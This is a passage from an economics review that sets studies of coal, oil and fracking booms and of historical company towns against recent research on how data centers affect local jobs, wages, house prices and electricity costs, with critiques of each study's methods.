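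People born in the fracking counties earned over 8 percent more for several years, peaking at about 9 percent in the 2015 survey. Part of the gain lasted after drilling slowed. Workers outside mining gained almost as much, with a peak of about 8 percent. The chance of having a job rose by at most 2.3 percentage points, and that gain faded after 2014. These estimates are probably low for people who stayed, because only 56 percent of those born in the fracking counties were living in one in 2000. The earnings figures are also not adjusted for local living costs, so they overstate the gain for renters whose rent went up.

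Han and colleagues call the period after 2014 a downturn rather than a bust because companies drilled fewer new wells, but never as few as before the boom. Their result doesn't contradict the losses of the 1980s, since the fracking counties have not yet been through anything similar.

A particular worry is that a boom can tempt young people out of school. An earlier study of coal found that local education levels fell during booms. Kovalenko (2023), in *Natural Resource Booms, Human Capital, and Earnings*, followed Texas public school students through the fracking boom. High school students with the weakest academic records worked and earned more, and the extra earnings lasted to ages 24 and 25. Those ages are too early to show whether the students benefited over a working life.

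How much a region gains from a boom depends in large part on who gets the jobs. ISER's *Who benefits from an oil boom?* (2020) summarizes University of Alaska Anchorage research on the North Slope, where a boom began in 2006. The researchers compared the area with a statistical stand-in built from places without the boom. Employment on the North Slope rose, but the entire increase went to people who lived elsewhere.

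### Why the results conflict

The studies follow different groups, use different comparison groups and end at different times. The last column shows where each group stood relative to its comparison group.

| Study | Follows | Compared with | Years | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and colleagues | 32 coal counties | 139 counties without coal | 1969–1989 | Jobs about 3% lower at the end |
| Jacobsen and Parker | Oil-rich western counties | Nearby rural counties without oil | 1969–1998 | Income per head about 6% lower after the bust |
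| Allcott and Keniston | Counties with more oil and gas | Counties with less | 1969–2014 | Real wages about 1% higher on average |
| Matheis | Counties as their coal output changed | Counties without coal, and the same counties in other years | 1870–1970 | Population slightly higher over 30 years |
| Nason and colleagues | 81 counties with mine closures | 39 coal counties without | 2001–2021 | Jobs 6% lower at the end |
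| Jacobsen and colleagues | Households in oil counties | Similar households elsewhere | 1969–2012 | $7,600 lower in total |
| Han and colleagues | People born in rural fracking counties | People born in rural counties far from fracking | 2000–2022 | Earnings still somewhat higher |

The years a study covers explain much of what it finds. A study of the western oil counties that ended in 1980 would have found that oil had helped them. Nason and colleagues begin their main comparison just before the mines closed, so they measure the harm from losing coal but not any earlier gains from having it. A county deciding whether to accept a mine needs to know both.

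The comparison group matters just as much. Rural counties without coal show how a coal county might have fared if it had never had coal. Coal counties whose mines stayed open show how it would have fared if its mines had lasted, a much more prosperous alternative. A county whose mines closed could therefore have done much worse than counties that kept their mines, but slightly better than counties that never had coal.

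Because people move in and out, a county's average income can also make its existing residents look better or worse off than they are. Migrants made the oil boom look better for residents than it was. If better-paid people leave in a bust, the county's average falls by more than the incomes of those who stay.

### Which predictions hold for extraction

The county comparisons give the least support to the prediction that resource booms crowd out other industries. Total manufacturing grew alongside oil and held roughly steady alongside coal. Crowding out appeared only among factories that sell to distant markets and, in the West, among farms. Even there, Allcott and Keniston found none of the lasting damage to productivity that would make it a serious problem.

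The weak-linkages explanation is partly right. Mining and drilling create a meaningful number of other local jobs over five years. Nason and colleagues cite a study of fracking by James Feyrer and others, who found that each million dollars of oil and gas generated $243,000 in wages and $117,000 in royalties within 100 miles. That is more than a third of the value, a larger share than an enclave would typically keep, although a circle that size takes in dozens of counties. The linkages look weaker later, when the region lacks new industries that could outlast the mine.

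The construction slump has the best support, if busts in general count as evidence for it. Each mining job lost took more local jobs with it than each mining job gained had added, and the western oil counties suffered because people had invested as though the boom would last. But these busts followed a fall in prices rather than the end of construction, so they show only how badly losing a large payroll can hurt a local economy.

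The evidence on outside ownership is indirect. When the mines closed, output fell by 14 percent and total wages by 8 percent, which suggests that much of the value of that output had not gone to local workers. Some of it would have paid for machinery, so the gap between the two declines doesn't measure profits sent elsewhere.

Modern evidence mostly goes against the idea that employers control local labor markets. Wages outside mining rose in both the coal boom and the fracking boom, as they would if employers were competing for workers. This evidence all dates from after 1969, when most miners could drive to another job, so it has little bearing on the company towns of 1900.

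None of these comparisons measured budget dependence or unequal bargaining, and a study within one country is poorly suited to testing unequal bargaining. Matheis chose the United States partly because its national institutions were much the same everywhere, but in the theory of Mehlum and colleagues, differences in institutions determine which places gain and which lose.

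## What county comparisons show about data centers

Economists have begun to study data centers with the methods they used on coal and oil counties, but they have far fewer places to compare. The National Association of Realtors found that 92 percent of American counties have no data center and 1 percent have ten or more, according to Real Estate News' *Will data centers impact housing?* (2026). Every estimate of how data centers affect a county therefore rests on the small and unusual group of counties that have them.

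### Why forecasts promise too many jobs

Most of the job figures that residents hear before a vote come from input-output models. An analyst enters the project's planned spending into a model based on a table of what each industry buys from the others. The model estimates the indirect jobs at suppliers and the induced jobs at the shops where workers spend their pay. The total is the sum of these jobs and the staff on site.

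That total is a gross figure. The model assumes a region has an unlimited supply of workers at the going wage, so nobody who takes a job at the data center leaves another employer short. If a hospital's electrician moves to the data center and the hospital can't find a replacement, the county gains no jobs, but the model counts one. The model also leaves out any business that closes or moves because rents or power prices went up.

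In *Data Centers and Local Job Creation*, the Ball State University economist Michael Hicks thinks that careful input-output studies measure gross jobs fairly well. He cites a study of Sarpy County, Nebraska, which estimated that a data center brings 154 jobs a year during construction and 37 afterward. Officials are mistaken when they read such figures as net gains. National totals are even less useful to a county. For *What satellite images of the night sky say about the economic impact*, Straight Arrow asked the Data Center Coalition, a trade group, about local effects. Its spokesman replied that the industry had supported 4.7 million jobs nationwide in 2023. Hicks puts employment in data processing and hosting at a little over 500,000.

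### Counties that were already growing

Comparing employment in counties with and without data centers can overstate the centers' effect, because developers tend to build in places that are already doing well. In *Data Centers and Local Labor Markets*, Bahar and Wright (2026) found that private employment grew 13.6 percent from 2003 to 2007 in counties that later hosted data centers, compared with 7.8 percent in other counties. Using a simple regression, they estimated that data centers raised employment by 15 percent, but the estimate fell to between 4 and 5 percent when they matched host counties with others on a similar growth path.

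Hicks ran into the same problem in Texas, where state tax records show when data centers arrived. Using quarterly data from 2000 to 2024, he compared employment changes in counties that got a data center with changes over the same period in counties that didn't. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups were growing at the same rate beforehand. The counties failed his test of this for total employment, professional services and construction as a whole, so he drew no conclusions from those comparisons.

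Hicks found no significant change in employment in the information sector as a whole. Data processing, a narrower category, gained an estimated 153 jobs per opening, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. The only significant gain was about 195 jobs per opening in nonresidential building, and it did not show up clearly when he tracked employment quarter by quarter around each opening.

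Hicks concludes that the net effect on jobs is zero, but his numbers don't support a conclusion that strong. His estimate of 153 jobs has a wide margin of error, so it is consistent with no gain or a gain of a few hundred. In a county with a million workers, a gain of 150 would be indistinguishable from normal fluctuations.

Hicks's warning about job categories is more widely useful. Nationally, data processing gained 256,000 jobs after 2010 while telecommunications carriers lost 294,000. Hicks suspects that many of these workers stayed at the same companies and were reclassified under a new industry code. A study that finds more data processing jobs in a county may partly be measuring this reclassification.

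### Before and after the first opening

Yue and Zeng (2026), in *Data centers boost jobs 4% in cities*, followed counties across the country before and after their first data center and compared them with similar counties that had none. In the first three years employment rose by 0.9 percent, wages by 1.1 percent and the number of businesses by 1 percent. In the longer run the gains were about 3.5 percent for employment, 5 percent for wages and 4.7 percent for businesses. Building permits rose by 16.1 percent and household income by 1.9 percent.

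The gains are hard to interpret because they build up slowly. Counties that attracted more data centers within five years of their first one gained more, so part of the long-run effect comes from later projects. Some of it could also come from advantages the host counties already had. A county with good power lines, fiber-optic cable and a growing workforce will probably keep growing faster than its neighbors whether or not anyone builds a data center there.

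### From 4,400 jobs to fewer than 200

Bahar and Wright tried to remove those advantages in two ways, and the results changed a great deal between them.

The May 2026 version of the paper covers 93 counties that got their first large data center between 2008 and 2024. It compares each one with a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix of counties without data centers whose combined employment had tracked the host county's before the opening. Six years after the opening, host counties had 4 to 5 percent more private jobs than their synthetic controls, 11 percent more construction jobs and 22 percent more information-sector jobs. Wages were about 3 percent higher. In the median host county, the gain in private jobs was about 4,400.

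That is a lot of jobs for buildings that typically employ 50 to 200 people each, and some of the paper's other results also suggest that the matching did not fully remove growth that had already begun. Counties with one large data center gained 5.8 percent, while counties with two or more gained only 2.5 percent. If data centers caused the growth, counties with several should have gained more. Bahar and Wright also tried using high-voltage substations to predict where data centers would go. But the substations also predicted growth in manufacturing, finance, and hotels and restaurants, which data centers have no obvious way of causing, so Bahar and Wright kept this method only as a rough check.

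The type of data center seemed to matter. Information jobs rose by 43 percent in counties with only hyperscale sites and fell slightly in counties with only colocation sites. The hyperscale counties started with small information sectors, so the increase came to about 290 jobs. Bahar and Wright thought that hyperscale companies were drawing in fiber installers and other suppliers. Their addendum eight days later, *What Industries Cluster Around Hyperscale Data Centers?* (2026), found that telecommunications jobs, the category for fiber installers, had risen in both types of county. Most of the difference came from "other information services", a category that then included search engines and online publishers.

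This finding is fragile, because the government changed the definition of the category in 2017 and 2022. In data through 2016, jobs in the category rose 123 percent in hyperscale counties. Among the 11 hyperscale counties whose first data center opened later, they fell 61 percent. Bahar and Wright attribute the fading gains to businesses moving into other categories. With so few counties, the change could also be chance.

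In an excerpt for a trade magazine, Bahar and Wright called the 22 percent figure the least settled of their findings. They then changed the comparison. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects*, which summarizes the revised paper, describes about 1,500 data centers and 52 projects that companies announced and then canceled. Canceled projects are a good comparison because their sites had also attracted developers, presumably for the same power, land and fiber.

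Compared with this group, data processing jobs in host counties rose by 56 percent over the first decade and telecommunications jobs by 43 percent. Wages didn't change, and home prices rose by 2 to 5 percent. The job gains amount to roughly 100 to 200 jobs in a typical host county.

An editor's note attributes the new results to an expanded sample, but the new comparison group probably mattered at least as much. The gains in the two narrow categories barely moved from the 64 and 40 percent in the May addendum. The rise in wages disappeared, and the summary no longer gives a figure for total employment. These changes would be expected if the broad gains in the May version came mostly from the kind of county that attracts data centers.

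The new comparison has its own problem, because the reasons projects fail may be related to how well a county's economy does. If a utility couldn't supply the power, the county may have had trouble attracting other employers too, which would make data centers look more beneficial than they are. If well-organized residents stopped the project, the county may be richer than the typical host, and the bias could go the other way. With only 52 cancellations, it would be hard to separate these cases.

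Bahar and Wright also looked at nighttime satellite images of nearly 800 sites, since economists often use light as a rough measure of economic activity. Wright told Straight Arrow that a data center appears as a bright dot that doesn't spread, while the area around a large factory gradually lights up. The test can't detect small gains, and offices and remote workers add little light. But 4,400 new jobs would probably brighten the surrounding streets, so the images fit the revised estimate better than the original.

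### The gap between metropolitan and rural counties

Yue and Zeng's clearest finding is that employment rose by about 4.1 percent and wages by 5.5 percent in metropolitan counties, while the gains in less populous counties were negligible. Unemployment did fall slightly in rural counties. Georgia Tech's *Data Centers Are Booming. Who Benefits?* reports their explanation that rural data centers often have fewer than 100 permanent workers and bring in many specialized services from outside the county. Cities already have the contractors, engineers and suppliers to do the work.

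The May version of Bahar and Wright's paper seems to contradict this, showing a gain of 5.6 percent in rural counties and 3.3 percent in urban ones. But it counts a county as rural if it had fewer jobs than the median host county, which had roughly 100,000 private jobs. Many of these "rural" counties would be metropolitan by the usual definition. The estimates also come from synthetic controls that Bahar and Wright later replaced. For both reasons, Yue and Zeng's result is the better guide for a truly rural county.

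### Using old geography to predict new data centers

Alvarez, Argente and colleagues (2026), in *Data Centers and Local Economies in the Age of AI*, took another route around the problem of site choice. They looked for an *instrument*, something that influences where data centers go but has no other effect on the local economy. Their version, from May, uses two:

fiber instrument = closeness to a long-distance fiber hub × growth of data center revenue in China

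college instrument = county's 1980 share of the country's urban college-educated population × growth of data center revenue in the rest of the world outside the United States

Alvarez and colleagues reason that foreign growth reflects worldwide demand for computing, not events in any one American county. They used the instruments to predict how much data center revenue each county had accumulated since 1995, then measured how jobs and prices changed with the predicted amount. The table shows the effect of a one-unit rise in the logarithm of revenue, which means about 2.7 times as much revenue. A value of 0.039 means an effect of about 3.9 percent.

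| Outcome | 1995–2005 | 1995–2020 | 1995–2020, comparing only counties in the same state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 0.022 | 0.039 | 0.026 (not significant) |
| Construction employment | 0.600 | 0.071 | 0.003 (not significant) |
| House prices | 0.239 | 0.177 | 0.136 |
| Electricity prices | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.001 (not significant) |

The house price figures are measured relative to 1995 prices. Prices in the average county more than doubled by 2020, so an increase equal to 17.7 percent of the 1995 price leaves homes about 8 percent more expensive than they would otherwise have been.

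Data centers raise construction employment much more over the first decade than over 25 years, as one would expect if most of the building work is temporary. The 25-year effect is still slightly positive, so it doesn't show construction employment falling below where it would have been without data centers. The exact sizes of these effects are doubtful because the government changed its industry codes in the late 1990s, which distorted the construction figures.

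In the last column, Alvarez and colleagues control for anything that affects a whole state, such as its laws or general growth. Three of the four effects are then no longer distinguishable from chance. For employment, this is partly because the estimate is less precise, since it keeps two-thirds of its size. The effects on construction and electricity prices almost vanish.

The college instrument has a deeper problem that comparing counties within a state does not solve. Places with many graduates in 1980, such as Boston, Seattle and San Francisco, later prospered in software, finance and medicine, and their house prices rose sharply. This would have happened even with few data centers nearby, but an estimate based on the college share would attribute some of that growth to data centers.

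The foreign revenue doesn't prevent this, because in each comparison the growth figure for China, or for the rest of the world, is a single number that applies to every county. Multiplying all the counties' college shares by the same number doesn't change how the counties compare, so the instrument is in effect just the 1980 college share. This instrument also dominates the predictions. In the 2020 estimates, its coefficient is 40 times its standard error, compared with 8 times for the fiber instrument.

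The size of some results supports this suspicion. When Alvarez and colleagues looked at whether a county had ever had a data center, instead of at data center revenue, having one was associated with about 19 percent more jobs and with house prices that were higher by 77 percent of their 1995 level. A few buildings with 50 workers each could hardly have such a large effect on a county. The results more plausibly reflect how places like Seattle differ from counties that no data center company ever considered.

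In a later version, Alvarez and colleagues dropped the college share from their instrument. The new instrument combines terrain where long-distance routes were cheap to build with the points where a data center can connect to the fiber network. It does not systematically predict how counties fared before the data center expansion, which is the right test. In the new estimates, jobs, wages and house prices still rise, and electricity prices rise only later. Some doubt remains because flat routes and old railroad corridors also attract warehouses and factories, but this version is stronger evidence that data centers have a positive effect on jobs.

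### Wages and house prices

The studies seem to disagree about pay. Yue and Zeng found that wages rose by 5 percent, while Bahar and Wright's revised results show no change. Alvarez and colleagues' May estimates don't support Yue and Zeng's finding. Total wages reported on tax returns rose by 5.9 percent per unit of data center revenue, but the number of returns rose by the same percentage, so the average wage per return did not change. The extra income came from more people earning, some of whom may have moved to the area.

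House prices probably rise a little across a county, though a home next to a data center may not gain. *The Effect of Data Center Development on Local Housing Prices and Rents* (Liu, 2026) compares homes within 1.5 miles of a site in Virginia or Texas with homes 5 to 10 miles away and finds an average price effect indistinguishable from zero. This result is compatible with the county-wide rise of 2 to 5 percent that Bahar and Wright found, because the comparison would miss a price increase shared by both groups.

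The Schar School's *Home Prices Are Higher When the House Is Near a Data Center* (2025) reports that homes closer to data centers in Northern Virginia cost more. This is only an association, since the roads, airports and employers that attracted data centers to the area also attracted home buyers.

If pay stays flat while home prices rise, homeowners gain and people hoping to buy a home lose. The revised results therefore suggest that a data center can make some residents worse off even though it adds jobs.

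### Electricity prices

Estimates differ on whether data centers raise or lower electricity prices. Yue and Zeng found that retail prices rose by about 5 percent after a data center began operating. They could measure this only where a utility served a small enough area to isolate the effect, and they consider this estimate less certain than their other results.

Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, found that between 2015 and 2024, a 10 percent increase in a state's data center capacity lowered its average residential rates by about 0.4 percent. They argue that a large part of every bill pays for power plants and lines that cost the same however much power flows through them, so a new customer that uses spare capacity helps pay for them and reduces everyone else's share. New plants can also be cheaper to run than old ones.

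Watten and colleagues' instrument for data center capacity was the length of interstate highway that the government planned for each state in 1947. It predicts capacity fairly weakly, although they used a statistical test designed for weak instruments. States with long planned highways also tend to have more open land for wind and solar power, which might have held down prices even without data centers. Two of the three researchers work at EPRI, the electric power industry's research institute.

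Both findings could be true. A large new customer can push up prices in a small utility's territory while a state with plenty of spare capacity sees its average fall. Watten and colleagues warn that supply shortages could reverse their result, and forecasts of much faster growth suggest this could happen. In *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) estimated that 38.9 gigawatts of announced projects in Texas would raise residential costs by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour in a representative case. About two-thirds of the increase would come from higher wholesale prices.

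### What 150 permanent jobs can do

A simple calculation helps to judge the larger estimates. Suppose a campus has 150 permanent workers, and each of their jobs brings as many others as a new mining job did in Appalachia in the 1970s, which was 0.174 within a year:

150 × 0.174 ≈ 26

The county gains 176 jobs. If it had 10,000 jobs before, that is an increase of 1.8 percent, which residents might notice. If it had 100,000, the increase is less than 0.2 percent.

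The multiplier might be higher for data centers. At coal's five-year figure of 0.72, there would be 108 additional jobs instead of 26. It might be lower if many of the workers commute. Wright told Straight Arrow that data center jobs often go to people from outside the community, especially in rural areas.

Bahar and Wright's May paper implies a much higher multiplier of 2.27, or about 340 extra jobs for the same campus. This figure is based on an estimated gain of 1,640 jobs in the median hyperscale county, spread across four data centers with an assumed 125 workers each. With 75 workers each, the multiplier would be 4.46, and with 200 it would be 1.05. The multiplier also depends on the total employment estimate that is missing from the revised summary.

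Yue and Zeng's long-run gain of 3.5 percent would mean 3,500 more jobs in a county with 100,000. To produce that gain alone, a campus with 150 workers would have to bring about 22 other jobs for each of its own, far more than any estimate for mining. Later data centers and years of continuous building could account for some of the gap. The rest is probably growth that would have happened without the data centers.

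### Newer sites are different

Almost all of this evidence comes from data centers much smaller than the AI campuses companies now propose. The May figures from Alvarez and colleagues stop in 2020, when only 7.6 percent of counties had a data center. Bahar and Wright's data run to 2024, so they could measure six-year effects only for data centers that opened by 2018.

Developers are also building large data centers in less populated areas than before. According to Atlanta Agent Magazine's *Is the data center boom affecting residential real estate?*, the typical large data center that opened in 2026 had 32 homes per square mile around it, down from 116 in 2017. Large data centers due to open in 2027 are a median of 34 miles from a major city center. If Yue and Zeng are right about rural counties, the average effects in these studies are too optimistic for such places.

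Size could also have the opposite effect. A construction crew of 1,500 is small for a metropolitan county but huge for a county with 5,000 workers, and none of the older projects show what happens when the crew leaves. The evidence on whether newer projects bring more jobs is mixed. The May version of Bahar and Wright's paper found larger gains from data centers that opened between 2015 and 2019 than from earlier ones, while Hicks found the reverse in Texas.

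### Crowding out and weak linkages

County comparisons give little support to the prediction of crowding out, at least through the labor market. Wages don't rise in the revised Bahar and Wright results, and neighboring counties don't seem to lose jobs. In the May version, private employment in counties next to hyperscale hosts rose by 1.1 to 1.4 percent over the first three years, then returned to normal.

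These studies don't show whether data centers crowd out other industries by raising electricity prices. To find out, researchers would have to track power-intensive factories in places where a data center has raised prices.

The evidence for weak linkages is much stronger. The revised estimate of 100 to 200 jobs is very small for projects that often cost more than $1 billion, and Yue and Zeng found almost no spillover outside metropolitan areas. In their addendum, Bahar and Wright tracked online job postings around hyperscale sites before and after they opened. Within five kilometers, postings from other data center and cloud companies almost tripled, though this figure comes from only 17 sites. Postings from software publishers and technology consultants didn't rise. This suggests that the businesses that cluster around a data center are mostly other data centers, which have the same weak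 linkages.

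## Company towns and enclaves in the historical record

The wage studies that weigh against employer control date from after cars became common. Evidence on the company towns of around 1900, where the employer sometimes also hired the police, comes from leases, payrolls, store accounts and government inquiries.

### Pullman, Illinois

Pullman's Palace Car Company built railroad sleeping cars and ran them on about three-quarters of the country's track. In 1880 it bought 500 acres near Chicago and built a factory and a town with brick homes, churches, parks and a hotel. According to the United States Strike Commission's *Pullman's Palace Car Company*, part of the federal inquiry into the 1894 strike, the company needed skilled workers and expected pleasant surroundings to attract them and keep them content. Until 1893 it paid good wages and its rents caused no complaint, though it would not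 let employees buy land in the town and build on it.

The depression of 1893 stopped most orders for new railroad cars. George Pullman told a committee of workers that employment had fallen from 5,816 to about 2,000 by November, according to the United States Strike Commission's *Pullman Company's Statement*. The company took what work it could get, at prices that averaged less than cost, and cut wages. The United States Strike Commission's *The Pullman Strike* puts the average cut at about 25 percent between September 1893 and May 1894. The company did not lower managers' salaries or rents, so a rent that had taken a quarter of a worker's pay took a third after a 25 percent cut.

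The two sides argued over whether the rents were fair. The commission found them 20 to 25 percent higher than rents for similar homes in Chicago and nearby towns, without counting the parks and sewers. The company replied that its housing earned only 3.82 percent a year on its cost. It had set rents to earn 6 percent, according to its statement in *The Strike at Pullman*. Both sides could be right, because a landlord who builds an expensive town can charge high rents and still make a poor return.

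The stronger evidence of control is that workers didn't feel free to rent elsewhere. The company insisted that housing and employment were "in no way tied together", but the commission concluded that people stayed in company housing because they expected the company to favor its own tenants when work was short. The company doctor treated injured workers, but he also took written statements from them about the cause of the accident and then urged them to accept the company's offer. If they sued, he usually testified for the company.

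In May 1894 a committee of Pullman workers asked managers to restore the old wages. The managers refused and fired three committee members the next day, according to the Newberry Library's *In the Shops*. About 3,000 people walked out. In late June the American Railway Union, which most of the strikers had joined, began refusing to handle trains with Pullman cars, and rail traffic west of Chicago almost stopped. The US attorney general obtained a court order against the boycott, President Cleveland sent 10,000 troops, and soldiers killed at least a dozen civilians. The factory reopened in August with wages unchanged.

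Illinois then sued to revoke the company's charter. The state's complaint, set out in the Supreme Court of Illinois' *People ex rel. Moloney v. Pullman's Palace-Car Co*, lists homes for 12,000 people, two churches, a theater, gas and water systems, and a farm that used the town's sewage to grow celery and cabbages. The company won in the lower court, but the state supreme court reversed in October 1898, with three judges dissenting. According to the National Park Service, the court held that the charter covered only manufacturing, so the company had to sell its other property. The Newberry Library's *John McLean* notes that it began selling the homes and shops in 1907. The ruling meant the company could no longer be its workers' landlord, but it could still set wages as before.

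### Coal camps and the company store

Coal companies usually built towns because their mines were far from existing towns. Boyd, in *The Company Town*, reports that in the early 1920s 65 to 80 percent of miners in Southern Appalachia and the Rocky Mountains lived in company towns, compared with 10 to 20 percent in most of the Midwest. Leases generally let the company evict a miner on short notice, usually five days, and companies used this power against strikers. Some companies also kept peddlers and deliveries from rival stores out of town.

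The best-known complaint is that company stores overcharged miners and kept them in debt so that they couldn't leave. Fishback (1986), in *Did Coal Miners “Owe Their Souls to the Company Store”?*, argued that competition between mines limited this. Miners choosing between mines would compare wages, rents, store prices and living conditions together, so a mine that charged more for flour would have to pay more per ton of coal or lose miners to other mines. A store could therefore be the only one in town without making miners worse off than they would be elsewhere.

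Prices fit this argument fairly well. A federal survey in 1922 found that company stores charged 4.2 percent more than independent stores in southern West Virginia and 7 percent more in Alabama. Flour cost more in the remote New River district than in Charleston, but Fishback notes that freight charges explained about half the difference. Earlier, some companies had charged far more for particular goods. Boyd cites a 1913 article that found an average markup of 62 percent on the black powder miners used for blasting.

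Debt also tied fewer miners to their employers than the legend suggests. Many companies issued scrip, a private currency for the company store, as an advance on wages, and paid the remainder in cash on payday. Companies seldom let a debt run for more than two weeks, and most miners had no more than 60 percent of their pay deducted. A miner who had already spent 60 percent of his pay might owe nothing but would have little cash for a move. Some who needed cash before payday sold their scrip to saloons or shopkeepers for 65 to 85 percent of its face value.

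Many miners left their employers, which is the best evidence that they could. The Stonega company paid the fares of new recruits, and between 1910 and 1923, 16 to 37 percent of them left without doing any work, often for other mines. During one upturn, the nonunion operator Jairus Collins attracted workers by cutting his store's prices "to the bone".

Sanitation shows a similar pattern. In 1922, sanitation in coal towns was about as good as in cities their size, though worse than in major cities, and company towns did about as well as independent towns in the same region. Boyd also reports Fishback's finding that companies with exceptional sanitation, such as flush toilets, paid wages about 3.4 percent lower, so miners in effect paid for the toilets themselves.

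Boal (1995), in *Testing for Employer Monopsony in Turn-of-the-Century Coal Mining*, measured employer power more directly, using records from nonunion coal counties in West Virginia from 1897 to 1932. He estimated how much employers had to raise pay to attract more miners, which determines monopsony power. He found that the required increase was modest in the short run and very small in the long run, so employers had little lasting power to hold wages down.

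### Where leaving was harder

Boyd concludes that coal miners moved between mines within a district but not between districts. Boyd built a food price index to compare districts and found that prices were as much as 15 percent lower in places such as Illinois and Ohio, where few miners lived in company towns. After adjusting for food prices, incomes in a district like Illinois were about 70 percent higher.

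That doesn't contradict Boal, whose counties were all in West Virginia, but the 70 percent could have other causes. The index covers only food, which took about 45 percent of a miner's budget in southern West Virginia and 30 percent around Illinois. Illinois miners also had a union, which gained bargaining power from a large strike in 1898. Fishback points out that many people moved in and out of the coal industry, which would have limited the gap between districts.

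Coal employers in Illinois had more power in the 1890s. Rubens (2024), in *Labor Market Power and Factor-Biased Technology Adoption*, estimated from mine records that they took a third of the industry's rents in 1890 and almost half by 1902. Rents are the gains left after miners receive what they could have earned elsewhere. One benefit of greater employer power was that owners who kept more of the gains had more reason to buy coal-cutting machines. In Rubens's model, a further increase in that power would have raised machine use by 21 percent but reduced coal output by the same percentage, because owners would have hired fewer miners to keep wages down.

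The worst abuses happened where employers physically stopped workers from leaving. *A Temptation to Lawlessness* (Bailey 1991) describes West Virginia cases from 1903 to 1908, most of them in railroad construction and lumber camps. Labor agents in New York and other cities recruited immigrants, often misleading them about the work, and the employer advanced the cost of travel. Guards then kept the workers from leaving until they had paid off the debt. In Raleigh County, a contractor named Harmon roped six Italian laborers together and tied them to his mule to drag them back to camp. Police stood by until a justice of the peace cut the men loose, and he then urged them to go back and work off their debt.

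These cases involved at least one coal operator, Samuel Dixon. A federal grand jury indicted him and six other men for peonage (forced labor to pay off a debt) in April 1908, according to West Virginia Archives and History's *On This Day in West Virginia History*.

*Unfettered*, a Bet On It blog post on Fishback's work, argues that a harsh employer would soon run out of recruits because its workers would write home to complain. That protection fails if the employer controls the mail. An official letter in West Virginia Archives and History's *Peonage in West Virginia* passes on a complaint that a company had locked workers in a railroad car for six days on bread and water and intercepted their letters and telegrams. A contractor who would leave once the track was finished also had less reason to protect his reputation than a mine owner who needed workers for decades.

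The investigator Gino Speranza, who visited the camps in 1903 for an Italian immigrants' society, blamed their remoteness, the shortage of workers and the pressure of deadlines. Mine owners faced labor shortages too, and some responded by cutting store prices. A shortage helps workers only if they can quit, and in these camps that depended on police and county prosecutors, who often did nothing. Governor White told Speranza he had no power to make them act.

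### Bananas in Costa Rica, silver in Peru

The United Fruit Company held a large land concession in Costa Rica from 1899 to 1984 and was the only employer in its banana regions. In *Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development*, Méndez and Van Patten (2022) used censuses from 1973 to 2011 to compare places just inside the concession's boundary with places just outside it. They chose a stretch of boundary whose position was unrelated to how well off either side would otherwise have been. People inside the concession had a higher standard of living, and the difference persisted after the company left.

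In the draft that Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten (2020) circulated before publication, households inside the boundary were 29 percent less likely to be poor in 1973, and 56 percent of that gap closed over the next four decades.

Company documents show that the firm, though it had no local rivals, built schools and health facilities because it had trouble attracting and keeping enough workers. By 1955 it had built 62 primary schools on its land, according to an early draft quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Politically incorrect paper of the day* (2019). Between 1947 and 1963 it spent an average of 23 percent more per student than the government did. Méndez and Van Patten also found that the company invested more where workers could move more easily.

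The comparison can't measure United Fruit's effect on Costa Rica as a whole. If the company drew the best workers from just outside the boundary, those places would have become poorer and the gain inside would look larger than it was. The gain also depends on workers being able to leave. Méndez-Chacón and Van Patten warn in *Multinationals, Monopsony, and Local Development*, a summary of their early draft, that a foreign company can leave both the area and the country worse off if workers can't easily move.

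From 1573 to 1812, the Spanish authorities in colonial Peru forced more than 200 communities to send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines, under a draft called the *mita*. The economist Melissa Dell compared districts on either side of the draft's boundary in *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010). Almost two centuries after the draft ended, household consumption was about 25 percent lower on the side that had sent workers, and stunted growth in children was about 6 percentage points more common.

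The mine owners had no need to attract drafted workers, so they had no reason to build schools for them. Another cause, according to Dell, is that the authorities discouraged large private estates in the draft districts because the estates would have competed for the same workers. Elsewhere, estate owners later pressed for roads, and the draft districts still have fewer roads.

### Copper in Chile

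Boyd attributes the decline of American company towns largely to cars and highways, which let miners live elsewhere. Miners could then switch employers more easily, but mining companies lost their main reason to build houses and schools.

Many miners in Antofagasta, Chile's copper region, now live in other parts of the country and travel in for shifts, so much of their pay leaves the region. Researchers there have debated whether modern mining is an enclave or a *cluster*, meaning a group of related firms that benefit from being near one another. A cluster of engineering and equipment firms might keep selling to other customers after the copper runs out.

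Officials and mining companies have promoted Antofagasta as a cluster. Arias, Atienza and Cademartori, in *Large Mining Enterprises and Regional Development in Chile* (2014), found that the region was closer to an enclave, because the large companies dominated their suppliers and firms cooperated little. A region can therefore have many suppliers without being a cluster if those suppliers depend on the same few customers.

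The same doubt applies to hyperscale data centers, since Bahar and Wright's evidence suggests that the facilities that cluster around them are mostly other data centers. Fiber installers and electricians may gain steady customers, but if nobody else nearby needs that much of their work, they are in a similar position to Antofagasta's suppliers.

### Why a data center has little hold over local workers

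In *Extracting WV 2.0*, a student project at West Virginia University, Giles, Magers and colleagues look for the patterns of coal extraction in the state's new data centers, including its effects on land, labor and communities. The comparison is weakest on labor. Pullman employed 5,816 people before the depression, while a data center's permanent staff of about 50 would hold 0.5% of the jobs in a county with 10,000 jobs. An employer of that size can't set local wages, and its electricians and technicians have skills that other firms want.

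Because a data center employs so few people, its owner is also not under the pressure that led United Fruit to build schools. Fifty families with two children each would add 100 pupils, and the existing schools could probably take them. The company may still pay for a road or a classroom, but probably to win permits or goodwill. That reason weakens once it has permission to build, whereas United Fruit had to keep its workers for as long as it grew bananas.

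A company that employs almost nobody in a county can still have power over it, for instance as the county's largest taxpayer. Coal miners could protect themselves by quitting or striking, but neither would help residents whose schools depended on the company's taxes.

### Camps for construction crews

Data centers need a large on-site workforce only during construction, and that stage has brought back employer-provided lodging. Bisnow's *Developer Launches Strategy To Build Modular Workforce Housing* reports that Target Hospitality, a Texas firm that housed oil, pipeline and mining crews, is now turning to data centers, and describes the company's settlements as effectively self-contained towns.

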